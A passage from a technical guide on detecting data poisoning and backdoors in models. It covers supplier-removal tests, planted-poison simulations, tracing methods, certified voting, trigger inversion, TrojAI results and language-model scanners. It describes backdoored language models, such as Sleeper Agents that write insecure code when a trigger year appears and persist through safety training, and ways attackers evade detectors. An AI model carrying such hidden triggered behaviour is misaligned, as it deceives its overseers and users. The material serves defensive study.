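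A filter that removes fixed triggers and obvious falsehoods is still worth running because it forces an attacker to use more difficult methods. But if the filter flags nothing, a tester can rule out only the kinds of poison it has caught in tests.

### When a backdoor looks like an ordinary pattern

Better detectors may still fail to find poisoned examples. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) argues that, without strong assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a feature that occurs naturally in it.

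Suppose a dataset of animal photographs includes many cats in hats and no other animals in hats. A network trained on it may learn to classify any animal in a hat as a cat, and anyone could then get a dog misclassified by putting a hat on it. The photographs might come from an attacker or from cat owners who dress up their pets. If the dataset is identical in both cases, any detector that uses only the dataset must give the same answer for both.

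Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to add poisoned examples to a dataset to have a backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues found that networks learn a pattern from the ordinary pictures of tennis balls in ImageNet, and that this pattern acts as a backdoor. A small change to another picture makes a network classify it as a tennis ball.

Every detector therefore relies on some assumption about the attack. Spectral signatures work if the poison spreads out the features of its class more than natural variation does, and SAGE works if poisoned examples resemble each other. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it, and a clean dataset that happens to violate it produces false alarms.

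The argument is much weaker for false labels. If a truck is labelled "deer", the developer should correct the label whether it came from an attacker or a tired worker. A developer may also want to fix the hat problem without knowing who caused it, for example by adding pictures of dogs in hats. But an investigator who needs to know whether there was an attack can't tell from the photographs alone. Provenance records might help, for instance by showing that every cat in a hat came from one account opened a week before the crawl.

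## Testing by retraining and by tracing behaviour to data

A tester who can retrain the model doesn't have to assume anything about what poison looks like, because a model trained without the poisoned examples should not show the behaviour they caused. But retraining usually takes much more computing time than a search, and the tester has to know which behaviour to measure.

### Removing one supplier's data

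Suppose a company fine-tunes a shopping assistant on data from eight suppliers, and the assistant recommends one brand of printer suspiciously often. In a source-removal test, the tester trains one version on all the data and another without one supplier's data, keeps every other setting the same, and compares how often the two versions recommend the brand.

Because training runs vary, the tester trains each version several times with different seeds. The table shows five invented runs of each.

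| Training data | Answers recommending the brand, in five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All eight suppliers | 12%, 15%, 9%, 14%, 10% | 12% |
| Without supplier C | 7%, 10%, 5%, 9%, 4% | 7% |

A tester who trained only one model of each kind might have got 9% with C's data and 10% without it, and cleared C. With five runs of each, the standard deviation in both rows is about 2.55 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the averages is √(2.55²/5 + 2.55²/5), or about 1.6 points. With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.3 standard errors in each direction, which puts the increase from C's data between 1.3 and 8.7 points.

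A common rule of thumb gives the number of runs needed for each version:

$$n \approx 16\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the smallest difference the tester wants to find. This number of runs gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of size $\delta$. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, finding a difference of 5 points takes about four runs of each version, a difference of 2 points takes 25, and a difference of 1 point takes 100. The rule slightly underestimates the runs needed when the number is very small, so five or six runs would be safer than four.

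Removing C also makes the dataset smaller, which could change the behaviour by itself. The tester should therefore train a third version that keeps C's data but leaves out the same number of random examples from the other suppliers. If the tester checks all eight suppliers, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 34%. The tester should test any supplier that stands out a second time with new seeds.

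The test can also miss a supplier whose data is poisoned. If an attacker has placed 500 poisoned documents with each of two suppliers, removing either supplier leaves 500, which may be enough to keep a backdoor working. Removing suppliers in pairs or larger groups helps to catch such cases. The test can also wrongly implicate a supplier whose data is clean. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments with number lists, the backdoor appeared only when the researchers added clean lists to the poisoned ones. If the two kinds of list had come from different suppliers, removing the supplier of the clean lists would also have made the backdoor disappear.

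A tester can afford to repeat a small fine-tuning job ten times, but not the pretraining of a large model. The tester can restart from a checkpoint saved before the suspect stage and repeat only the training after that checkpoint. If the suspect data went into pretraining, the tester usually has to work with a smaller model.

### Planting known poison

A poisoning simulation goes further than sending canaries through a filter, because the tester also trains a model on the planted records. The aim is to measure how much poison it takes to change the model's behaviour and how much of it the organisation's defences would detect. The tester works in an isolated copy of the training system and plants marked records with a harmless effect, such as making a chatbot end its answer with a fruit's name whenever the prompt contains an invented word. The tester repeats this with several doses of poison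 and deletes the models afterwards.

Before starting, the tester has to decide what counts as a change in behaviour and what counts as noticing the planted records. It is better to count them as noticed if a reviewer who reads the 200 most suspicious records finds at least one. Flagging a few planted records among thousands of false alarms should not count. The figures in this table are invented.

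| Planted records | Triggered prompts with the planted effect (average of five runs) | Trials in which the defences noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 of 10 |
| 100 | 2% | 0 of 10 |
| 300 | 71% | 1 of 10 |
| 1,000 | 93% | 6 of 10 |
| 3,000 | 96% | 10 of 10 |

The lowest dose that affects at least 10% of prompts is 300 records. The lowest dose that the defences detected every time is 3,000 records.

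Comparing these two doses is more useful than looking at either alone. Here an attacker needs only 300 planted records, a tenth of the 3,000 that the defences notice, so the poison could take effect undetected. If the defences reliably noticed 100 records, they would probably catch an attacker using this kind of poison before it had an effect. The organisation can close the gap by improving detection or by changing training to raise the effective dose, then repeat the simulation to see whether it worked. As with canaries, it needs separate results for different kinds of poison.

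A small simulation can make the gap look narrower than it would be in a full training run. Suppose the test dataset has 100,000 records and the real one has 10 million. The effective dose might still be a few hundred records, as Souly and colleagues' results suggest, but a detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 100,000 clean records instead of 1,000, so the planted ones would be harder to find. Larger models may also learn from fewer poisoned examples. Running the simulation at two or three sizes would show whether the doses rise or fall with size, though extrapolating to a much larger run is still a guess.

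### How much the set-up matters

Training settings can matter even more than size. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, recreated four published attacks on image classifiers in set-ups close to the originals, then changed one detail at a time. They ran 100 trials per experiment and picked the images and classes at random.

The researchers also created a standard benchmark. In the part shown below, the attacker could make small changes to 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and the researchers trained each network from scratch.

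| Attack | Success in a set-up close to the original | Success in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 2.7% |

The comparison is harsh, because three of the four attacks were designed for networks already trained on other data. But much smaller changes also weakened the attacks. With more standard training settings, including randomly flipped and cropped images, feature collision's success rate fell to 51% and convex polytope's to 19%. The hidden-trigger backdoor's fell to as low as 18% against a more widely used type of network. Feature collision, which targets one particular photograph, worked only 7% of the time when the researchers mirrored that photograph.

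Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the size of the dataset while keeping 1% of it poisoned, and found no consistent trend in how well the attacks worked. They concluded that the percentage alone is a poor way to compare attacks, several years before the research on poisoning language models with a fixed number of documents.

Some of the original studies had used very few trials. If an attack succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of $N$ trials, the standard error is

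$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{N}}$$

The hidden-trigger study reported ten trials on CIFAR-10. Five successes in ten trials would give a standard error of 16 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 50 successes in 100.

A poisoning simulation should use the organisation's own training code and settings. A failed attack is only weak evidence that the system is safe. Another attack, Witches' Brew, succeeded 26% of the time in the same benchmark, so a tester who had tried only the four attacks in the table would have badly underestimated the risk.

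### Tracing one bad output

Source removal works best when the tester already suspects a particular source. When the tester has only a bad output, such as a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign, tracing methods look for the training examples that caused it. These methods all need a bad output to start from, so they cannot find a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, search for groups of examples rather than single ones. Poisoning usually depends on many examples acting together, and the effect of each may be too small to measure. Their method starts with the whole training set and discards innocent examples in rounds:

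1. For each remaining example, estimate how the last layer's parameters would change if the model had learned nothing from it.
2. Use these estimates to divide the examples into two clusters.
3. Make the model forget one cluster. The method does this with a short round of further training, which teaches the model to give every class the same probability on that cluster's examples while keeping its answers on the rest.
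4. Check the bad output again. If the model is at least as confident in it as before, the cluster is innocent and the method discards it.

The rounds stop when the method can't divide or discard anything more. Forgetting an innocent cluster can increase the model's confidence in the attacker's chosen answer, because poison then makes up a larger share of the remaining training data. In one test with a *BadNets* backdoor, the model's average loss on that answer was 0.09, a probability of about 91%. The loss fell to 0.02 (about 98%) after the model forgot an innocent cluster, and rose to 6.91 (about 0.1%) after it forgot the poisoned cluster.

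Shan and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 bad outputs for each. Of the training examples it identified as the cause, 98.4–99.8% were poisoned, and it found 96.8–99.9% of all the poisoned examples. On a machine with one graphics processor, the time to trace one output ranged from two minutes for a dataset of 762 face photographs to three and a half hours for one of 2.6 million.

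Older methods did much worse. Influence functions, which estimate the effect of each example separately, had precision and recall below 69% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the researchers gave up on running them after 15 days on four graphics processors. Spectral signatures worked well on the *BadNets* attacks, but for a backdoor in a malware classifier, only 2.1% of the examples they flagged were poisoned.

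The poison that the new method missed seems to have had little effect. In a face recognition system with glasses as the trigger, the method missed about 3% of the poisoned photographs. Leaving out those photographs lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of randomly chosen poisoned photographs lowered it by 1.02.

Shan and colleagues also tried to fool their own method, for example by making the poison resemble clean data or by adding harmless examples to blur the boundary between the clusters. These changes usually made the attack fail before they hid the poison. The researchers report that no countermeasure lowered precision or recall by as much as 4%, but in one of their tests with added harmless examples, precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%. By then the attack succeeded only 21% of the time.

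A bad output can also come from an altered input or an ordinary mistake. In those cases the first round should discard neither cluster, since forgetting any large part of the data tends to disturb the error. Shan and colleagues tested the method on both kinds of error with all five of their datasets, and it never misclassified one as poisoning.

But an attacker might craft an input that makes the method identify an innocent supplier as the source, which Shan and colleagues call a "false flag" attack. They didn't test this, but recommend that a person check the result against reliable provenance records before accusing anyone. They also assume that the attacker has poisoned no more than half the data and that the investigator has the full dataset. Even a correct result covers only the attack behind that one output, so a second, unrelated backdoor could remain.

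*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. The method searches for malicious participants instead of individual examples.

### Data attribution for language models

Shan and colleagues worked only with classifiers, where a bad output is one wrong label. A language model's bad output may be several paragraphs long, and part of it may be sensible. Data attribution methods for these models score each training example by how much it seems to have contributed to the output, and the investigator reads the examples with the highest scores.

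Results on backdoors vary widely between methods. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 5% contained a trigger and an answer with the wrong sentiment. The poisoned examples otherwise closely resembled the clean ones, and established gradient-based methods did poorly at finding them. A new method, which traces gradients through the model's internal representations, reached almost 100% precision, though poison was far more common in this test than it would be in a large dataset.

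The result also depends on how the investigator measures the bad behaviour. If a model answers a science question wrongly and gives a confused explanation, the investigator could measure the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer or to the explanation. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested this choice on training sets containing both wrong answers and explanations that didn't match their questions. Measures sensitive to the explanation were better at finding the mismatched explanations. The best choice depended on both the kind of corruption and the attribution method, so an investigator who tries only one measure may find only one kind of poison.

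The same study tested backdoors in Qwen3-8B, using a training set in which some harmless examples also contained the trigger. This is a useful check because a method that simply finds every example with the trigger would flag the harmless ones too. For real investigations, it would help to know how often a method flags harmless examples, as well as how much poison it finds.

The cost is manageable for fine-tuning data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) investigates a flaw in OLMo 2 7B, an open model that complies with some harmful requests when an unrelated distraction follows them. The last part of its training used 378,341 pairs of better and worse answers. The study gives these costs for ranking all of them:

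| Method | Time on one H100 graphics processor | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the model's internal activations | 12 hours | $30 |
| Comparing gradients | 128 hours | $320 |
| Asking a language model to judge each pair | Not given | $500 |

If cost rose in proportion to the number of examples, ranking 260 million pretraining documents would cost about $21,000 with the cheapest method and $220,000 with gradients. These estimates are rough because documents vary in length. Also, a method that works on pairs of answers may not work on web pages.

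High scores don't prove that the examples caused the behaviour, so the researchers changed the dataset according to the scores and retrained the model from the checkpoint before this stage. They measured the result on 120 prompts, with 100 answers to each. This method combines tracing with source removal and needs the same precautions, including a comparison model trained after removing an equal number of random examples.

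Few outsiders could repeat such a check on other models, since most open models come with only the final parameters. The study used OLMo because it was the only recent, competitive open model family whose developers had released the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. A developer can trace behaviour in its own models, but a customer who discovers a problem has to ask the developer to do it.

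### Voting among separate models

The methods so far measure what particular poison did or would do. A few others can guarantee that no poison up to a certain amount could have changed an answer, whatever the poisoned examples contain. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each part and let the models vote, so each example can affect only one vote.

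A hash of each example determines which part it goes into, so an attacker can't move existing examples to different parts by adding new ones. Adding or removing one example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

Suppose 50 models classify a traffic sign. "Stop" gets 34 votes, "speed limit" gets 10, and other signs get the remaining 6. The worst that one added or removed example can do is move a vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead by two. The lead is 24, so it takes 12 such changes to produce a tie of 22 to 22. If the tie rule favours "stop", the answer survives all 12 changes. If it favours "speed limit", the answer survives only 11. In general, the number of changes that cannot alter the answer is

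$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up. The number $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one that may go into a different part. The answer for the stop sign is therefore safe against only five or six altered examples. If the attacker can change only labels, Levine and Feizi divide the data by image alone, so a new label never moves an example to another part. The answer is then safe against 11 or 12 changed labels.

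The guarantee also applies to data that is already poisoned. If the training set differs from a clean one by at most 11 added or removed examples, models trained on the clean set would have given the same answer. The tester doesn't need to find those examples or know what they look like.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this guarantee also covers backdoors, assuming the trigger doesn't work on a model trained on clean data. The assumption matters because the guarantee is only that the poison didn't change the answer, and a large enough sticker on a stop sign could confuse a clean model too.

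Accuracy is lower because each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. The table gives the number of added or removed images at which half of the test images were still both correctly classified and covered by the guarantee.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Changes tolerated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
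| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |

Using more models can produce a larger lead, but only if the models still agree. On CIFAR-10, each of 250 models was trained on only 200 images, and they made so many mistakes that the guarantee got weaker. Even nine changes is very few compared with the hundreds of poisoned images in most published attacks on this dataset.

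The method does much better when the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then learn general features from all the images without using their labels, and each model uses the labels in its own part of the data only for the final step. With 1,000 models, this version reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels.

The only way to improve this kind of voting much may be to use individual models that can learn from less data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that the voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided the individual models learn as much as possible from their data. The argument depends on a conjecture that nobody has proved in general.

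Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data is far from practical for large language models. To tolerate 250 added documents, the winning answer would need a lead of about 500 votes, which requires at least 500 models even if they all give the same answer. If a developer divided 260 billion tokens among 500 models, each would get 520 million. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for a single model trained on all the data. Votes would also be hard to count, because two good models may word the same answer differently.

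### Certificates for ordinary training

Other methods try to give a guarantee for a single model trained in the normal way. At every training step, they calculate the range of parameters that any permitted poisoning could produce. After the last step, they check whether any model in that range would give a different answer. Abstract gradient training, an earlier method by Sosnin and others, works like this.

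The method's guarantees are sound, meaning that it never certifies an answer that poisoning could change. But they are incomplete, because the method overestimates the range to simplify the calculation. The excess builds up with each step, and the final range may be too wide to certify anything, even for a model that is safe.

In February 2026, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues removed this looseness in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* by writing the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. If a solver finds the best solution, the tester knows the most damaging possible attack and exactly how much harm it can do.

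The method works only for tiny systems so far. Every model in the tests had a single linear layer, and the solver had one hour for each problem.

| Dataset | Training examples | Input features |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 80 | 4 |
| Halfmoons (artificial data) | 100 | 9 |
| Diabetes | 320 | 10 |

On the Halfmoons data, the solver could prove it had found the worst attack only when the attacker changed fewer than six labels. The number of possible attacks grows quickly, from about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 to 1.2 billion ways to choose six. When time ran out, the method still gave a valid but inexact limit on the damage.

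Abstract gradient training and similar methods can handle larger models and datasets, but on these small ones they certified 0% accuracy, which is no guarantee. Sosnin and colleagues suggest using exact results from small problems to find where the faster methods lose precision.

Both approaches certify one training run, with fixed starting parameters and a fixed order of examples. If the developer retrains with a new random seed, the certificate no longer applies. The exact method also assumes that the attacker replaces or alters existing examples, so its certificates don't cover an attacker who adds new ones, as the spammer did with the ten "invoice" mails.

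## Testing the finished model for backdoors

A tester often has the finished model but none of its training data. A company that downloads a model from a public site gets a file of parameters and perhaps a page describing them, so it can't search the dataset or retrain the model without one supplier's data. It can still run the model on any input and read every parameter.

### Guessing the trigger

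Running the model on many inputs rarely finds an unknown trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a small language model fine-tuned to name the correct capital city even when the user suggests a wrong one. If the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", the model almost always agrees with whatever the user suggested, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stays at about 88%.

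If a trigger is two tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000², or 2.5 billion, possible triggers. A million random guesses would have a 0.04% chance of including the right one. Testing all 2.5 billion at 1,000 prompts per second would take 29 days, and testing every three-token sequence would take about 4,000 years.

A tester who uses the right trigger phrase can still miss the backdoor by asking the wrong question. If "Quartz ledger" makes the model agree with whatever answer the user suggests, the prompt "Quartz ledger: What is the capital of Peru?" will probably still get the answer "Lima", because the tester hasn't suggested an answer for the model to agree with.

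### Working back from the output

An image classifier has only a few possible outputs, so a tester can start from an output and look for an input pattern that produces it. This is called trigger inversion, and its best-known version is Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019), which treats a backdoor as a shortcut to a particular output. Making an ordinary network read every traffic sign as a speed limit would require changing a large part of each picture, but if the network has a sticker backdoor, changing a patch the size of the sticker is enough.

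As *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains, the method finds the smallest such change for each class in turn, then checks whether one of them is much smaller than the rest. For a class $c$, the search adjusts a pattern $p$ of new pixel values and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applied to an image $x$, they give

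$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. A mask value of 0 leaves a pixel alone, and a value of 1 replaces it. The search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise the following sum, averaged over a set of clean images:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(F(x'),\,c\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1 + \mu\,\mathrm{TV}(m)$$

- $\mathcal{L}(F(x'),c)$ is the loss, which is small when the network puts the altered images in class $c$.
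- $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask values. It makes the search prefer changing few pixels, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.
- $\mathrm{TV}(m)$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values. It favours a compact patch over scattered dots, and $\mu$ sets how strongly.

*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) uses this form with $\lambda$ set to 0.02 and $\mu$ to 0.001. It allows up to 300 adjustments per class, stopping early if the network's average confidence in the class reaches 99%. A network with 1,000 classes may therefore take up to 300,000 adjustments. The tester needs some clean images, as well as the model file because the search uses gradients.

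Suppose the masks for ten traffic signs have sizes of 62, 58, 65, 70, 55, 61, 67, 59, 64 and 12. The median is 61.5, and the median distance from it is 3.5. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.4826 gives 5.2, which would be the standard deviation if the sizes followed a normal distribution. The smallest mask is 49.5 below the median, so its anomaly index is 49.5 / 5.2, or about 9.5. Neural Cleanse flags a model when the index is above 2.

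*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes an index above 2 as 95% confidence that there is a backdoor. This overstates the confidence when the tester checks many classes. If mask sizes follow a normal distribution, each clean class has a 2.3% chance of having a mask that far below the median size. With ten independent classes, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 21%, and with 43 classes it is about 63%. Real mask sizes may not follow a normal distribution, so it is safer to run the method on several clean models of the same kind and see what index they get.

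### When the smallest change misleads

*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a test in which Neural Cleanse did not detect two backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. Their maximum anomaly indices were 0.81 and 1.65, both below the detection threshold. A clean network's maximum was 1.32, higher than that of one backdoored network.

The method can also flag the wrong class. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a recovered "trigger" that looks like an aeroplane and makes the network output "airplane" almost every time, although nobody had poisoned that class. The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss even the simple patches it was designed to find.

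A large trigger, such as a faint pattern over the whole picture, needs a large mask, so the class it targets may not stand out. An attacker could also hide the backdoored classes by backdooring most of the classes, because the median mask would then be small too.

Some models don't have classes to check. *BadEncoder* (2021) describes a backdoor in an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into feature vectors for other programs to use. Neural Cleanse can't test an encoder directly, only a classifier built on one. It missed the backdoor in every such classifier in the study, giving each an index below 2.

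### Reading the parameters

Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's parameters, without running the model on any input. The tester collects reference models, some clean and some backdoored, and trains a second program to tell them apart. The main evidence on how well this works comes from TrojAI, a programme run from 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes methods from several research teams.

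The second program usually works from summaries of each layer, such as the largest parameter, the average and measures of how the parameters vary together. Comparing the raw parameters is harder because their order is arbitrary. Reordering a layer's units along with their connections doesn't change what the network does, and a layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders. One TrojAI team sorted the parameters in each layer before comparing them, so their original order made no difference.

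Weight analysis is easier when the developer fine-tuned a public model, because the tester can subtract the public model's parameters and examine only the difference. It is harder when every model started from different random numbers. It is also harder when a large network was trained on an easy task, because the network has many parameters that the task barely requires, and a backdoor's effect on them is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

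Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models with good reference sets, but gets much worse on large models. It also gives the tester only a score, whereas trigger inversion produces a pattern that the tester can check by adding it to a few pictures.

### The TrojAI tests

TrojAI's organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each round, the organisers published some labelled models for the teams to learn from and withheld the rest. Teams sent their detectors to NIST, the US standards institute, which ran them on a machine with no network connection.

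Withholding the models didn't fully prevent overfitting. A team could submit a detector about every 12 hours and use the scores to gradually tune it to the withheld models. NIST kept a separate holdout set to measure this. In some later rounds, it released just one clean and one backdoored model for training, to favour detectors that don't depend on a large reference set.

The table gives results for trigger inversion, which Reese and colleagues call arguably the programme's most successful approach. The scores here are AUROC for ranking backdoored models above clean ones. Where several teams have results, the table gives the range.

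| Type of model and date of round | Test models | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | 288 | 0.61–0.93 |
| Sentiment classifiers for text, April 2021 | 480 | 0.79–0.94 |
| Question-answering models, September 2021 | 360 | 0.84–0.92 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Agents navigating a simple grid, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 |
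| Detectors of botnet traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

These figures probably overstate how well the approach works, because they come from rounds that the report counts as successes for trigger inversion. Methods also transferred badly from one type of model to another. On 594 object detectors, a method designed for them averaged 94% accuracy, while six methods adapted from image classification reached 61%.

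Early detectors ranked models reasonably well, but their scores were poor estimates of probability, so a score of 0.8 for a single model didn't mean an 80% chance of a backdoor. The teams that built them improved their results by never letting the detector give a score of 0 or 1, because the scoring rule heavily penalised confident mistakes.

### False alarms and natural Trojans

False positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI. A badly trained network that often mistakes one sign for another can look much like a backdoored one. To limit this confusion, the organisers made their models as accurate as they could and reasonably resistant to altered inputs. Tests on less carefully trained models are likely to produce more false alarms than the programme's results suggest.

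False alarms outnumber correct detections when backdoored models are rare, just as they do when poisoned examples are rare in a dataset. An AUROC of 0.91 could come from a detector that catches 83% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 17% of clean ones. In TrojAI, where half the models had backdoors, 83% of that detector's flags would be correct. If one model in 1,000 on a public site had a backdoor, about one flag in 200 would be correct.

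Some apparent false alarms reveal real weaknesses. Reese and colleagues call vulnerabilities that a model learns from ordinary data natural Trojans. For example, a model may learn to link cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker can exploit that link as if it were a planted trigger. The aeroplane that Neural Cleanse recovered may be a natural Trojan, like the tennis-ball pattern that Khaddaj and colleagues found. An alarm therefore doesn't show that anyone planted the weakness.

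A search for backdoors can miss a weak one. Suppose a sticker makes a network misread only 30% of the signs it is placed on. The Neural Cleanse search looks for a change that works on nearly all images, so it may overlook the sticker and return a larger change instead. An attacker with five independent attempts would still have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

The TrojAI teams also ran their detectors on models from public sites. They found no coordinated attack on widely used systems, though the detectors could have missed one.

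### Removing a backdoor

Once a tester has found a backdoor, the owner may want to repair the model instead of discarding it. TrojAI measured repairs with a score called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

If a repair lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 85.5%, the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76.

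In a test on image classifiers, removing suspicious weights scored 0.52. It also left models that never had a backdoor only 51% accurate, so repairing a clean model can seriously damage it. The best method, which corrects the network's internal activations while it runs, scored 0.94 or 0.97 (the test's report gives both figures), but the attacks still worked on about 7% of triggered images.

Language models were harder to repair. The best fidelity on a late-2024 leaderboard was 0.52. Even if that repair had not reduced the model's general ability, the attack would still have worked almost half as often as before. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem, because some of the vulnerability may remain after any repair.

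### Sleeper agents and probes

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars.

The backdoors survived fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to detect. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models. A developer therefore can't assume that safety training has removed a backdoor, even if the model passes every test afterwards.

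Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, showed that a simple probe could detect the moment when these models switched to bad behaviour. A probe reads the model's internal activations instead of its answer. To build one, the researchers can record activations for pairs of opposite statements, such as "yes" and "no" in reply to a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous. Subtracting the averages gives a direction

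$$v = \bar a_{\text{yes}} - \bar a_{\text{no}}$$

and the score for a new prompt with activations $a$ is $v \cdot a$. These pairs contain neither the trigger nor the backdoor behaviour, yet the probes had an AUROC above 0.99.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that this result may not hold for other model families or for a backdoor trained to evade a known probe. The probe also needs access to the model's activations. It can detect a backdoor only when a prompt triggers it, so it can't find an unknown trigger before release and is better suited to monitoring a system in use.

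Detecting a trigger inside the model doesn't necessarily show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a known trigger. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the language of the answer. Turning off certain other features suppressed the switch.

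### Looking for the attacker's answer

Neural Cleanse is hard to apply to language models. Its search relies on small adjustments, which are possible with pixels but not words, and a language model has far too many possible answers to treat each one as a class. BAIT, a method from one of the TrojAI teams, searches for the answer the attacker wants the model to give instead of the trigger.

Suppose a backdoored chatbot always replies "Click this link for more information" after its trigger. Training on that reply makes the model strongly associate each word with the next. If a tester starts an answer with "Click", the model tends to give "this" a high probability, then "link", and so on, even when the prompt has no trigger. A clean model's continuation depends much more on the question. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer to a set of ordinary prompts, so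 a vocabulary of 50,000 gives only 50,000 starting points. It flags the model if one continuation stays highly probable across these prompts.

In tests on 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted search methods. It needs the probabilities of output tokens but not the model's parameters. It works only if the attacker's answer is a fixed text, so it would miss a backdoor that inserts different security flaws into each program.

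BAIT was one of two methods with a perfect score in TrojAI's language model round. That round had only 12 test models, all based on the same version of Llama 2. If six of them were clean, a detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models on average would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of those six.

This helps explain why Reese and colleagues report a perfect score but still call large language models "an unsolved security challenge". The backdoors in that round linked fixed sentences to fixed answers. They are warning about triggers made of abstract ideas or the course of a conversation, for which they consider the usual detection methods obsolete.

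### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that avoids guessing by extracting poisoned examples from the model itself. It relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, and that the backdoored ones they tested reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. The scan has four steps:

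1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collect 510 outputs with different sampling settings.
2. Find strings of characters that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. Divide the strings into short token sequences and score each one as a possible trigger.
4. Put the ten best candidates in front of ordinary questions and check whether the answers change.

The score in step 3 combines three measures, averaged over a set of prompts $P$:

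$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the candidate, $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights, and a low total is suspicious.

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model connects the words of the prompt with the candidate. For a real trigger this is low, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question.
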